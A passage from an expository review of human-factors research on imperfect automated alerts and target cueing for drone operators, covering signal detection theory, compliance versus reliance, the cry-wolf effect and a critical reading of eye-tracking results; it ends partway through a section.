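# False alarms and misses in automated target cueing: experiments with drone and robot operators

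## Two kinds of cueing error, and two ways of depending on an aid

Automated target cueing is the use of software to direct a human operator's attention to something the operator needs to find, such as a vehicle in a video feed or a gauge that has drifted out of its safe range. The US Army calls its version, which detects likely targets in sensor data, aided target recognition (AiTR). A cueing aid can signal when nothing is there (a false alarm) or fail to signal when something is (a miss). Engineers can usually make one error rarer and the other more common by changing how much evidence the aid requires before it signals, so someone has to choose which error an imperfect aid will mostly make. From the early 2000s, psychologists, many of them with US Army funding, studied that choice in experiments where people supervised simulated drones or ground robots with help from aids that produced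 mainly false alarms or mainly misses.

Operators in these experiments do several jobs at once. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had student pilots fly a simulated drone to a set of coordinates, circle the target there and steer a camera to answer a question about it. Along the way, the pilots also searched for small camouflaged targets on the ground and watched for failures in the aircraft's systems. Only this last job came with an aid, a sound that went off when the software detected a failure. Watching for failures was the automated task, and the flying and searching were concurrent tasks.

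The gauges showed the raw data and stayed on the screen throughout, so a pilot who doubted an alert, or doubted the absence of one, could check them. But a pilot looking at the gauges was not searching the ground. Wickens and colleagues describe the whole value of the alert as grabbing attention when needed, so that the pilot doesn't have to watch the gauges continuously. They expect the benefit to grow when the automated task is hard to do by eye, or when the pilot has a lot else to do. Some aids offer no raw data. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) gives the examples of a remote smoke detector and an in-flight icing alert, where the operator can only follow the alert or ignore it.

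### Four outcomes and one threshold

The standard way to describe such an aid is signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how any detector, human or machine, separates real events from background noise. There are four possible outcomes. When a target is present, the result is a hit if the aid signals and a miss if it doesn't. When no target is present, a signal is a false alarm and the absence of one is a correct rejection.

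The theory treats the aid as reducing its sensor data to a single quantity of evidence. Evidence tends to be higher when a target is present, but noise makes it vary, so its values form two overlapping bell curves on one scale, one for empty scenes and one for scenes with a target. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the aid's sensitivity, written $d'$ ("d-prime"). The alert threshold is a point on the same scale, and the aid signals whenever the evidence exceeds it.

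When the curves overlap, any threshold produces some errors. If an engineer lowers the threshold, more targets clear it and misses fall, but more empty scenes also clear it and false alarms rise. Reducing both kinds of error requires moving the curves farther apart, which better sensors or a better algorithm can do.

Two experiments on a cockpit display that warned pilots of other aircraft illustrate how false alarms increase as misses are reduced. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, presented 46 real conflicts and 34 harmless passes. At a neutral setting, their two-state alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. At a lower threshold, it missed 4 conflicts and gave 16 false alarms. It was right on 60 of the 80 events at both settings.

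The experiments on drones and robots often made the contrast larger. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, used two imperfect aids. Dividing the counts for these aids by four gives a simple example with 20 events, 10 of which contain a target.

| | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | Alerts that are right | Silences that are right |
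|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid A | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 of 18 | 2 of 2 |
| Aid B | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 2 of 2 | 10 of 18 |

Aid A is prone to false alarms, and aid B is prone to misses. Each is right on 12 of 20 events, so each has a reliability of 60%.

They are also equally sensitive. The formula is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $H$ is the hit rate (hits as a share of all targets), $F$ is the false-alarm rate (false alarms as a share of all events without a target), and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite position, so it needs a correction first. The usual fix, which Dixon and colleagues apply to their human operators' scores, replaces a count of zero with half an event. Aid A then has 9.5 hits out of 10, and aid B has half a false alarm out of 10:

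- Aid A: $H = 0.95$ and $F = 0.80$, so $d' = 1.64 - 0.84 = 0.80$.
- Aid B: $H = 0.20$ and $F = 0.05$, so $d' = -0.84 - (-1.64) = 0.80$.

Aids A and B are in effect the same mediocre detector and differ only in their thresholds. Aid A's threshold is 1.24 standard deviations below the midpoint between the two curves and aid B's is 1.24 above it, as calculated by the formula $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H) + z(F)]$.

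The value of 0.80 depends heavily on the correction. With the original 80 trials, the same half-event correction gives a $d'$ of about 1.4 for both aids. The equality of the two $d'$ values is more trustworthy than the value itself, because it follows from the mirror symmetry of the counts. The aids' equal reliability, however, holds only when half the events contain a target. If only 10 events in 100 did, and each aid kept its hit rate and false-alarm rate, aid A would be right 28 times in 100 and aid B 92 times. An experiment that matches two aids on reliability therefore matches them only for its own share of targets, and in the field targets and faults usually occur in far fewer than half of events.

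The last two columns of the table matter most to the operator, who doesn't see hit rates. Manzey and colleagues argue that operators learn from experience roughly how often an alert turns out to be true and how often silence turns out to be safe. With each aid, the operator can be certain about two of the twenty events, while the aid is right on ten of the other eighteen and wrong on eight. Aid A gives an alert for all eighteen uncertain events, so the operator knows when to look, whereas aid B stays silent for all of them and the operator has to remember to look without a prompt.

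### Compliance and reliance

The human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer developed this difference between unreliable alerts and unreliable silence into a theory of how people depend on warnings. The theory grew out of an experiment reported in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001). Students did a visual detection task modelled on the control of a production process, with a warning indicator that was either on or off. Meyer varied how informative the warning was and how close it was to the display the students were judging.

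The students improved with practice and partly adjusted to the quality of the warning. But even at the end of the experiment they still responded to warnings that carried no information, and they found these especially hard to ignore when the indicator was integrated with the display. They also used good warnings less well than they could have. In a companion experiment, *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001), participants instead tended to ignore the poor cues and depend only on highly valid ones, although the mere presence of cues still changed how much risk they took. Responses to bad warnings therefore vary, and the display and the task seem to matter.

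Meyer suggested, based on his results, that trust in a warning system may have two dimensions, and he developed the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Compliance is acting when the aid gives an alert. Reliance is treating the aid's silence as a sign that nothing needs checking. An operator could be high in one and low in the other. For example, someone who runs to the window every time a nervous dog barks, and also gets up between barks to see whether anyone is there, has high compliance and low reliance.

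Researchers define compliance somewhat differently. Manzey and colleagues call operators compliant if they carry out whatever action the alert calls for, while Wickens and colleagues call them compliant if they drop their concurrent tasks and turn quickly to the gauges. An operator who turns at once but reads the gauges for several seconds before pressing the button is compliant in the second sense and hesitant in the first, so it helps to measure how fast people look as well as how fast they respond.

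The two aids in the example show how the theory leads to definite predictions. We assume the operator knows which way the aid errs, which is fair for Dixon and colleagues' experiment because they told their participants this.

Aid A never misses a problem, so the operator can ignore the gauges and give full attention to flying and searching until an alert sounds. The chance that an alert is false is 8 in 18, so it makes sense to check the gauges before acting, or to finish the current task before checking. Operators therefore respond more slowly to true alerts, and to some not at all, so it is the automated task that suffers.

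Aid B's alerts are always correct, so the operator can act on them immediately, as fast as with a perfect aid. But a target is present in 8 of the 18 cases where the aid stays silent, so the operator has to keep checking the raw data. These checks take attention away from the concurrent tasks, and performance on those tasks suffers. If the operator checks too rarely, performance on the automated task suffers as well, because nobody catches the targets the aid missed.

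False alarms should thus lower compliance and slow the automated task, while misses should lower reliance and draw attention away from concurrent tasks. In the strict version, each type of error affects only the corresponding kind of dependence. Dixon and colleagues think Meyer implied this independence without quite stating it, whereas Manzey and colleagues present it as his position. The strict version makes two predictions that are easy to test. During silent periods, people with a false-alarm-prone aid should do as well on the concurrent task as people with a perfect one, and after a true alert, people with a miss-prone aid should respond as fast as people with a perfect one. Experiments have supported the first prediction less well than the second.

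Alerts also interrupt the concurrent task, regardless of how much the operator trusts the aid. Aid A sounds 18 times in 20 events and aid B twice, so an operator who checks every alert must break off the concurrent task 18 times with aid A. Wickens and Colcombe point out that a lower threshold therefore has two opposite effects on concurrent work, because the operator can safely ignore the gauges between alerts but has more alerts to deal with. They suggest that this is why earlier experiments had found no clear pattern in concurrent-task performance when the threshold moved. A drop in concurrent-task performance under a false-alarm-prone aid is weak evidence of lost reliance unless the experimenter measured that performance while the aid was silent.

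### Crying wolf

The best-known part of this theory, the cry-wolf effect, predates the theory. In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms that nobody comes when the wolf does. Breznitz (1984), in *Cry Wolf*, built a research programme on this idea, studying what he called the false alarm effect in people facing a threat rather than operators at a console. He examined how the effect varied with the pacing of warnings and the probability of the threat, and whether explaining the cause of a false alarm could restore the credibility of the next warning. Human-factors researchers took over the name and use "cry-wolf effect" to mean a slower or absent response to true alerts after many false ones, which in Meyer's terms is a loss of compliance.

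Designers usually set the threshold low because they assume a miss is worse than a false alarm, and this produces more false alarms. When real events are rare, even a good detector's alerts can be mostly false. For example, a detector with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% ($d'$ = 3.3) is far better than aid A. If 20 of 2,000 events are real, it catches 19 of them but also raises 99 false alarms among the 1,980 empty events. About five in six of its 118 alerts are therefore false, even though its reliability is 95%.

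Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) likewise note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that often only a small proportion of real warning systems' alarms are true, even when the detectors are very sensitive and their thresholds very strict. Wickens and Colcombe cite conflict-detection systems in air traffic control in which well over half of the alarms may be false. In the laboratory, Getty and colleagues found a fairly sharp change in behaviour. According to the summary by Manzey and colleagues, participants mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of warnings were true, and mostly slowly when 25% were.

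Ignoring an alert is sometimes the right choice. According to Manzey and colleagues, a rational operator with no raw data to check would respond to every alert if the chance that an alert is true exceeds some cut-off, and otherwise to none. The cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so an operator is right to ignore an alert that is very likely false when a needless response would be a serious mistake. Operators can also depend on an aid too much. Wickens and Colcombe note that once an aid's reliability falls below roughly 75%, people may keep depending on it even where they would do better to ignore it. Meyer's students, who depended on worthless warnings, were an extreme case.

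Few people follow the all-or-none rule, though. In a 1995 experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, reviewed by Manzey and colleagues, 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true. Most participants matched their response rate roughly to the percentage of true alarms, which psychologists call probability matching. Only about one in ten responded to every alarm or to none.

Matching makes operators less accurate. When 75% of alarms are true, someone who answers every alarm is right 75% of the time. Someone who answers three in four, with no way of telling which are true, is right 62.5% of the time ($0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25$). This comparison treats the two mistakes as equally bad. If a missed danger is worse than a wasted response, as it usually is, matching is even worse by comparison. Ignoring some of the alarms in this way is a clear case of disuse, the neglect of an aid that would have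 helped.

An operator who can see the raw data can check an alert before deciding. A slow response to a true alert may then be a sensible precaution, if there is time for it. Whether ignoring the alerts altogether counts as disuse depends on how well the operator would do without the aid. With aid A, an operator who looks at the gauges after every alert will find all ten targets and make eight unnecessary checks, assuming the gauges are legible. An operator who ignores the alerts has to find the same ten by regular scanning. For a busy operator who seldom glances at the gauges, ignoring the alerts is disuse and probably harmful. An operator who is already watching the gauges, and would notice nearly every failure unaided, loses little by ignoring the alerts. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a comparison group with no aid as well as a count of unanswered alerts.

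Manzey and colleagues tested how much the chance to check alarms matters in four experiments with a total of 256 participants. The share of true alarms ranged from 10% to 90%. When half or fewer of the alarms were true and participants could not check them, most participants left a substantial number unanswered. This cry-wolf effect was much smaller when they could check, whether checking took little effort or more. The workload from concurrent tasks did alter the result, and people flying drones normally have a heavy load of such tasks.

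## Alerts for equipment failures while searching from a drone

Psychologists at the University of Illinois ran experiments with the drone simulation in which pilots fly, search the ground and watch for equipment failures at the same time. In the early experiments, the alert covered only the equipment gauges, so it could only indirectly affect how many ground targets pilots missed.

### The simulated mission

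The US Army wanted to fly more surveillance drones but had too few pilots. Each of its Hunter and Shadow drones took two people to fly, and the Army hoped that one person could eventually fly two or more. In *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control*, Wickens and Dixon (2002) based their simulation on an analysis of what Hunter and Shadow pilots do at Fort Huachuca in Arizona, and had one person do the whole job.

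A single monitor showed four windows: the camera's view of the ground, a map, a message box and a set of four gauges. The drone held its own height and speed, and the pilot steered by twisting a joystick. Each mission had ten legs of five to eight minutes. For the first 15 seconds of each leg, the message box showed the coordinates of a "command target" and a question about it. The command target was an easily seen building with tanks or helicopters beside it. On arrival, the pilot put the drone into a circling pattern, zoomed in with the camera and answered the question, for example how many tanks there were and on which side of the building they stood.

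On the way there, the pilot also looked for "targets of opportunity", which were camouflaged bunkers. Each looked about as wide on the screen as a finger or thumb held at arm's length, and pilots could rarely detect one without looking straight at it. A pilot who found a bunker had to circle it, zoom in and report the weapons around it. Wickens and Dixon describe this as extremely challenging, because the pilot had to keep the bunker in view while moving the camera and remembering which way was north.

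Each gauge had a white bar that drifted slowly up and down, and a move from the green zone into the red one signaled a failure. The bar stayed in the red zone for about 30 seconds unless the pilot reported the failure. Dixon and colleagues later noted that reading these gauges took very little thought. The gauges were difficult to monitor because they sat in a corner of the screen, away from the camera view.

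Wickens and colleagues give three reasons for choosing to automate equipment monitoring. Pilots rank it below flying and searching, so it is a natural job to hand over. Experts on the Army's drones had led them to think frequent failures were plausible. And an imperfect fault detector resembles other aviation alerts, such as collision warnings, so the results might apply to those too.

The first study had no error-prone aid. Eighteen student pilots flew the mission three times, once with spoken instructions and an audible alarm for equipment failures. The alarm helped them detect failures and respond faster during ordinary flight, but made no detectable difference while they were circling a target and inspecting it through the camera. Wickens and Dixon suspected that the pilots were so absorbed in the inspection that they either didn't notice the sound or chose to respond later. Detection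 was above 86% at every stage of the flight, so an alarm could not have raised it much, but response times during inspections didn't improve either. Alerts were evidently least effective during target inspection, which the later eye-tracking experiment used as its high-workload condition.

### First experiments with an imperfect alert

The following year, the same two researchers made some of the aids unreliable. Their 2003 report, which McCarley and Wickens summarise in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*, compared seven groups. One group flew without aids. Three had the fault alert, which was perfect for one group, 67% reliable and prone to false alarms for another, and 67% reliable and prone to misses for the third. Two had an autopilot, which was perfect for one group and could wander off course for the other. The last group had a perfect alert and a perfect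 autopilot.

Neither imperfect alert was better than no alert, but even the imperfect autopilot was useful. Automating the flying also helped pilots find more bunkers, while the fault alert did not, even when it was perfect. This is a problem for the theory, because it suggests that the alert freed little attention that pilots could use to search. Losing trust that silence means nothing has failed should then make little difference to their search.

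Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, reported two further experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants had the same mission of flying to waypoints, searching for targets and monitoring gauges. When the aids had low reliability, false alarms were associated with poorer performance on equipment failures, and misses with poorer performance on the concurrent tasks. Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance predicts this pattern, and Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two are "relatively independent of each other".

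The word "relatively" matters because Dixon and Wickens, with a third researcher, described the same data less neatly in Dixon and colleagues. They reported that a higher miss rate had affected only the measures of reliance, but a higher false-alarm rate had appeared to affect both reliance and compliance. They couldn't show this second effect convincingly because the measures of concurrent performance were too insensitive and the experiments had low statistical power, so they could easily have missed a real effect of moderate size. Participants in these early drone experiments also typically met only two or three errors of the main type. Under those conditions, the failure to find a drop in reliance is poor evidence that false alarms don't reduce it.

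In both experiments, the researchers inferred pilots' attention from their performance. A slow response to an equipment failure could mean that the pilot looked at the gauges late, or looked promptly and then hesitated. A pilot who overlooked a bunker may have been watching the gauges, or may have been looking straight at the camera view and failed to spot it. To tell these apart, the researchers had to record where pilots looked.

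### The eye-tracking experiment

Wickens and colleagues recruited 39 student pilots, paid them $9 an hour and had each fly one practice leg and nine experimental legs. Ten equipment failures occurred, with no more than two on any leg. If a pilot did not report a failure within 30 seconds, the screen flashed bright red and a loud alarm sounded.

The pilots were in four groups. One had no aid, and one had an alert that was always right. The third group's alert gave three false alarms and missed one of the ten failures. The fourth group's alert gave one false alarm and missed three of the ten failures. Pilots with an aid knew beforehand whether it was perfect and, if it wasn't, whether it was more prone to false alarms or to misses, but not how often it erred.

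Wickens and colleagues call both imperfect aids 60% reliable, apparently by counting four errors against ten failures. The alerts pilots heard were right more often than that. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded 12 times and was right 9 times, so 75% of its alerts were true. The miss-prone aid sounded 8 times and was right 7 times, or 88%. Even 75% is high by the standards of the earlier cry-wolf research. Participants in the study by Getty and colleagues mostly responded quickly when as few as 39% of warnings were true.

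The table gives the main results. "Low workload" means ordinary flight, and "high workload" means that the pilot was inspecting a target.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
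| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |
| First look at gauges after the alert (with no aid, after the failure), high workload | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Gaze on gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Gaze on camera view, low workload | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Targets of opportunity found, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

During ordinary flight, every group caught every failure, and pilots with any kind of alert caught them faster. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took less than a second longer than those with the perfect aid and were more than twice as fast as those with no aid, so the aid was useful despite its false alarms and there was hardly any cry-wolf effect.

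Under high workload, pilots with an imperfect aid did worse than those with none. Pilots with no aid caught 92% of failures, while those with the miss-prone aid caught 58% and those with the false-alarm-prone aid 42%. Pilots with no aid also responded fastest, and those with the false-alarm-prone aid slowest. All four groups did about equally well at the main task of flying to the command targets and reporting on them, so any harm from the aids was limited to the less important tasks.

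The evidence that the aids' effects depended on workload is strong, with $p$ below .01 for both detection and response time. (The $p$-value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the aids made no difference.) The evidence for a difference between the two imperfect aids is more mixed. For response time, $p$ is again below .01. For detection, Wickens and colleagues report .04, but this appears to be a one-tailed value, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed test would give about .07. Wickens and colleagues don't state how many of the ten failures occurred under high workload. If half did, the gap between 42% and 58% is less than one failure per pilot.

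The two percentages also measure somewhat different things. The false-alarm-prone aid sounded for nine of the ten failures, so most of the failures its pilots missed had very probably set off an alert. The miss-prone aid gave no alert for three of the ten, and the 58% combines these with the failures it did announce. Separate figures would have shown whether its pilots ever left a true alert unanswered. Without them, the 58% is a poor guide to how much those pilots trusted the alerts.

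It is harder to explain why either group did worse than pilots with no aid. A pilot who ignored the false-alarm-prone alert and watched the gauges as an unaided pilot does should have caught about 92% of failures. During ordinary flight, pilots with this alert did watch the gauges almost as much as the unaided group (11.3% of the time against 13.0%). But the drop in performance came during target inspections, which the gaze figures exclude. Busy pilots may have stopped glancing at the gauges because the alert was monitoring them, and then put off responding when it sounded. They would then have relied on the alert too much and complied with it too little at the same time.

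The groups may also have differed by chance. The degrees of freedom reported with each statistical test, which depend on how many people it included, correspond to about 30 pilots in most of the analyses instead of 39, and Wickens and colleagues don't account for the rest. With only seven or eight pilots per group, two or three weak ones could change a group's average a lot. Chance is unlikely to explain all of a drop from 92% to 42%, but the size of the harm is very uncertain.

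### Delay in looking and time spent checking

The clearest eye-tracking result was how long pilots took to look at the gauges after an alert. Wickens and colleagues measured this by going through the gaze records by hand for pilots who were scanning images. The first look came after 4.5 seconds with the perfect aid, 4.0 seconds with the miss-prone aid, and 16 seconds with the false-alarm-prone aid, more than half of the 30 seconds available. The four groups differed significantly overall ($p$ = .004).

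Pilots in the other two aided groups were just as busy inspecting targets, yet they looked within about four seconds. This rules out the simplest rival explanation for the slow first look, that pilots inspecting a target are too absorbed to hear the alert. The sound could pull pilots away from a target when they expected the alert to be true. The slow first look is a loss of what Wickens and colleagues call compliance.

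It is less certain why the pilots expected false alarms. They heard only three in the whole session, so some of the true alerts probably came before they had heard more than one. But the researchers had told them at the start that the aid would lean towards false alarms, so part of the delay may come from the instructions rather than from being misled.

Wickens and colleagues also estimated how long pilots spent checking the gauges once they had looked. They calculated that, compared with the perfect aid, the false-alarm-prone aid delayed the response by about 19 seconds and the first look by 11.5 seconds. They attribute the remaining 7.5 seconds to pilots examining the raw data to check that the alert was true.

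There are good reasons to doubt this figure. Pilots with no aid first looked at the gauge an average of 19 seconds after it failed, yet responded after an average of only 11.5 seconds. They can hardly have reported a failed gauge before looking at it, so the two averages must cover different events or follow different scoring rules, which makes subtracting one from the other unreliable. The subtraction also gives an odd result for the miss-prone aid. Pilots with that aid looked slightly sooner than those with the perfect aid but responded 10 seconds later, which would mean they spent even longer checking alerts that were nearly always true. A more natural explanation is that their average response time includes failures that came with no alert.

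The scoring of undetected failures could produce both problems. In the 2002 study, Wickens and Dixon entered the maximum of 30 seconds whenever a pilot missed a failure. The 2005 paper is silent on the matter, but suppose its response times followed the same rule. With the false-alarm-prone aid, 58% of high-workload failures went undetected, so the average for those that pilots did catch would be

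$$\frac{23.3 - 0.58 \times 30}{0.42} \approx 14 \text{ s}$$

The same calculation gives just under 4 seconds for the miss-prone aid, close to the 4.8 seconds with the perfect aid. This is roughly what we would expect if pilots answered its alerts at once and overlooked many of the failures it missed. For the false-alarm-prone aid, 14 seconds is shorter than the average time to the first look, which leaves no time for a long check.

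The design of the gauges also supports this interpretation, since a bar in a red zone takes only a moment to read. During ordinary flight, pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid took a total of 3.0 seconds to hear the alert, look, decide and respond. They may have hesitated longer when they were busy, perhaps by going back to the target between looks. But the time spent checking is a doubtful inference, whereas the experiment directly measured the delay in looking.

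### Where attention went while the alert was silent

The effect of misses should show up between alerts, when a pilot who doesn't trust the aid to report every failure has to keep checking the gauges. The gaze figures for ordinary flight fit this. Pilots with the perfect aid spent 5.7% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 13.0% for pilots with no aid, one of the firmest differences in the experiment ($p$ < .01). Pilots with the miss-prone aid spent 18.6%, more than pilots with no aid. Wickens and colleagues point out that the extra watching did not improve their detection of failures.

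At least some of the time came from the search for bunkers. Pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the camera view 45.5% of the time, compared with 56.4% for those with the false-alarm-prone aid and 58.7% for those with the perfect aid. The groups didn't differ reliably in how much they looked at the map, which the pilots needed for their main task.

These comparisons are statistically fragile. The difference between the two imperfect aids has a $p$-value of .03 for gaze on the gauges and .06 for gaze on the camera view, and Wickens and colleagues nevertheless call the latter significant. Both tests appear to be one-tailed, which is defensible because the theory predicted the direction, but two-tailed tests would give roughly .06 and .11. The researchers also ran many comparisons without mentioning any correction, which makes chance findings more likely.

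Each group's shares for the four windows should add up to no more than 100%, but they add up to between 104% and 111%, so the individual values are only approximate. If each group's figures are rescaled to total 100%, the groups keep the same order for both the gauges and the camera view, so the pattern probably holds.

Evidence that this shift of gaze made pilots miss bunkers is weaker still. Pilots found 82% of the bunkers with the perfect aid, 75% with the false-alarm-prone aid and 61% with the miss-prone aid. The test across all four groups gave $p$ = .10 when counting only periods with no failure under way, which is the right way to measure reliance. Pilots also took longest to respond to bunkers with the miss-prone aid, at 10.1 seconds against 6.5 with the perfect one, but the difference was not significant. If each leg had one bunker, as in the 2002 version, a pilot could find at most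 nine, and the gap between 61% and 82% would be about two bunkers per pilot.

The group with no aid is also a problem for the theory here, because it found 89% of the bunkers, more than any other group. Pilots with the perfect aid spent more time looking at the camera view than unaided pilots did but found slightly fewer bunkers. The difference is small enough to be noise, but it agrees with the 2003 result that a perfect fault alert did not improve the search. Pilots seem to do worse with a miss-prone aid than with none, perhaps because they know it will miss failures and overcompensate. Neither experiment gave evidence that a good fault alert helps pilots find more on the ground.

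One result goes against the idea that false alarms affect only compliance. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid looked at the gauges 11.3% of the time, about twice as much as pilots with the perfect aid (5.7%) and not reliably less than pilots with no aid. Their aid announced nine in ten failures, so they could have largely ignored the gauges while it was silent, as pilots with the perfect aid did. Wickens and colleagues found the extra checking somewhat surprising and suggest that false alarms created a general distrust, so that pilots came to think the whole system needed watching.

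The extra looks can't all have been responses to the false alarms, since three false alarms in a session of this length would account for only a small part of the difference. But the aid also missed one failure, and the pilots knew it was imperfect, so some checking during silence was reasonable even for a pilot whose reliance was unaffected by false alarms. The checking also seems to have taken little attention from the search, because these pilots looked at the camera view almost as much as those with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues saw the finding as further evidence against independence, but thought the statistical power too low for a strong claim. For their own experiment they used a false-alarm-prone aid that never missed a failure, and replaced the search for a few bunkers with a task they could measure continuously.

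## Aids that look for the targets themselves

A pilot can check a gauge alert by glancing at a coloured bar, but to check an aid's report of a camouflaged vehicle, the pilot has to steer the camera to the spot, zoom in and study a patch of ground that looks much like the ground around it, and may still be unsure afterwards. Checking whether the aid has missed a target is harder still, because the aid has given no location and the pilot has to search the whole scene. Experiments on target search therefore test the ideas of compliance and reliance in tasks where the raw data are much less help.

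### When checking takes work

Consider an operator who reports only those targets they have seen for themselves. A look is worth taking when

$$p\,h\,V > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that a target is there, $h$ is the chance that the operator recognises it on looking, $V$ is the value of finding it, and $c$ is the cost of the look in time taken from other work. With a gauge, $h$ is close to 1 and $c$ is perhaps a second, so looking can pay even if most alerts are false. Suppose that a look at a suspected vehicle takes ten times as long and that the operator recognises only half of the vehicles that are really there. Then $p$ has to be 20 times as high to justify the look. The same applies to looks during silence. Operators with hard-to-read raw data should check less of everything, which brings them closer to the position of someone with a remote smoke detector, who can only believe it or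 ignore it.

An aid's usefulness also depends on how precisely it marks a target's location. Graybeal, a psychologist at a US Army research centre, had soldiers search scenes without help, with perfect visual cues, and with cues offset from the threat by some angle. The cues helped substantially, but spatial imprecision had negative effects. When a cue is slightly off, the operator still has to search a small area, and an operator who finds nothing at the marked spot can't tell whether the alert was false or badly placed.

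The aid's errors are also harder to notice. Wickens and Colcombe list the obviousness of errors among the factors that may affect how much people depend on an aid. In the eye-tracking experiment with gauges, the red flash and loud alarm after an unreported failure revealed even the aid's misses. A vehicle that both the aid and the pilot overlook simply passes out of the camera's view. False alarms are slightly easier to notice, but a pilot staring at a dark patch among trees may not be able to rule out a vehicle. Unless someone tells operators how often the aid errs, they have poor evidence for judging its accuracy, especially its misses.

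Operators can also be wrong when they check an aid's answer. In the earlier example, aids A and B are each right on 12 of 20 events. Aid A's 18 doubtful answers are all alerts, and aid B's 18 are all silences. Suppose an operator who looks closely at a spot judges it correctly 80% of the time. The table shows how many of the 20 events the operator would get right on average.

| What the operator does | With aid A | With aid B |
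|---|---|---|
| Ignores the aid and judges all 20 by eye | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Accepts the 2 answers that are certain and judges the other 18 by eye | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| Also takes the aid's word on half of the other 18 | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Takes the aid's word on everything | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Compared with working alone, this operator would get less than half an event more right by using either aid perfectly, and four fewer right by believing it completely. But an operator whose own judgement was no better than a coin toss would get 10 right alone and 12 by obeying the aid. The reliability at which an aid stops being useful therefore depends on how well the person does without it. The table also leaves out what may be the largest benefit of an alert in a real search, sending the operator to a place they might never have looked.

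### Cued search with nothing else to do

Maltz and Shinar (2003), in *New Alternative Methods in Analyzing Human Behavior in Cued Target Acquisition*, studied target detection with imperfect cues. They varied the aid's false alarms and misses independently, whereas changing an aid's threshold reduces one but increases the other. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, summarises their finding that people detected targets less well when the aid gave more false alarms, but not when it missed more targets. She notes an important limitation: the participants had no concurrent task.

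Participants had no concurrent task, so the result fits the compliance-reliance model quite well. Misses draw extra attention to the raw data, but a participant whose aid often missed targets could search the picture without taking attention from other work. The experiment could not show the harm that misses do to other work, so it is poor evidence that false alarms are worse overall.

Raising one error rate while holding the other fixed also makes the aid a worse detector. An aid with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a $d'$ of 2.56. Raising its false-alarm rate to 40% lowers $d'$ to 1.53, and so does raising its miss rate to 40%. If the two error rates rose by similar amounts, the loss of sensitivity was similar too, so it can't explain why only false alarms did damage.

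How the false alarms had this effect is less clear. Wickens and Colcombe cite Maltz and Shinar as showing that many false alarms can lead an operator to ignore the aid's advice, which would be a loss of compliance. They also cite the same study for nearly the opposite claim, that people may keep depending on an aid whose reliability is below about 75%. Both claims can be true, at different levels of reliability or of different people, but the first problem calls for giving operators a reason to look at true cues, and the second for giving them a reason to doubt false ones.

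### A target detector in the drone simulator

Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006), in *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, added the missing concurrent task. Their aid looked for military targets in parallel with the operator of a simulated drone, and the targets were very difficult to detect. They varied the aid's reliability and its threshold, so that its errors were mainly false alarms or mainly misses. They also varied whether target detection or the concurrent task had priority. According to Dixon and colleagues, who describe the 2005 technical report on this work, the mission was similar to the earlier ones, but the gauges now had a perfectly reliable alert. Any distrust would then concern the target detector, and pilots had no reason to keep watching the gauges.

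The abstract of the 2006 paper lists four results, but its only performance-related number is the reliability of 0.6, and it includes no group sizes or statistical tests. It is evidence for the direction of the effects but not their size.

An aid with a reliability as low as 0.6 improved human performance. In the eye-tracking experiment, by contrast, busy pilots with supposedly 60% reliable gauge alerts did worse than pilots with none. Task difficulty probably explains much of the difference. Busy pilots caught most gauge failures unaided, so alerts could improve their performance only a little but could worsen it a lot. In a very difficult search, even a poor detector may find targets that the person would miss.

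The aid that helped also had a reported reliability of 0.6, well below the 75% mark. If an aid's errors divide evenly between misses and false alarms and half the events contain a target, a reliability of 75% corresponds to a $d'$ of 1.35, and 60% to 0.51. But Wickens and colleagues may have counted errors only against the number of targets, as the researchers apparently did with failures in the eye-tracking experiment. In that case, the aid may have been much better than 0.6 suggests. Either way, 75% is a doubtful rule for hard searches, because the reliability at which an aid begins to help depends on how well operators perform without it.

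According to the abstract, compliance and reliance could "partially" account for the effects of the threshold, whichever task had priority. Priority also mattered more with the miss-prone aid. This second result follows directly from the model. If the aid misses many real targets, the number found depends on how hard the operator searches. Operators who put the search first should then find more targets, but draw more effort away from the concurrent task. With the false-alarm-prone aid, most targets come with an alert, so extra searching helps less.

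### How attention to an aid could do harm

Directing attention to the false-alarm-prone aid lowered the combined performance of the human and the aid. The model explains why extra attention might help little in this condition, but not why it would reduce performance. The abstract doesn't specify which measure fell, and at least two explanations are plausible.

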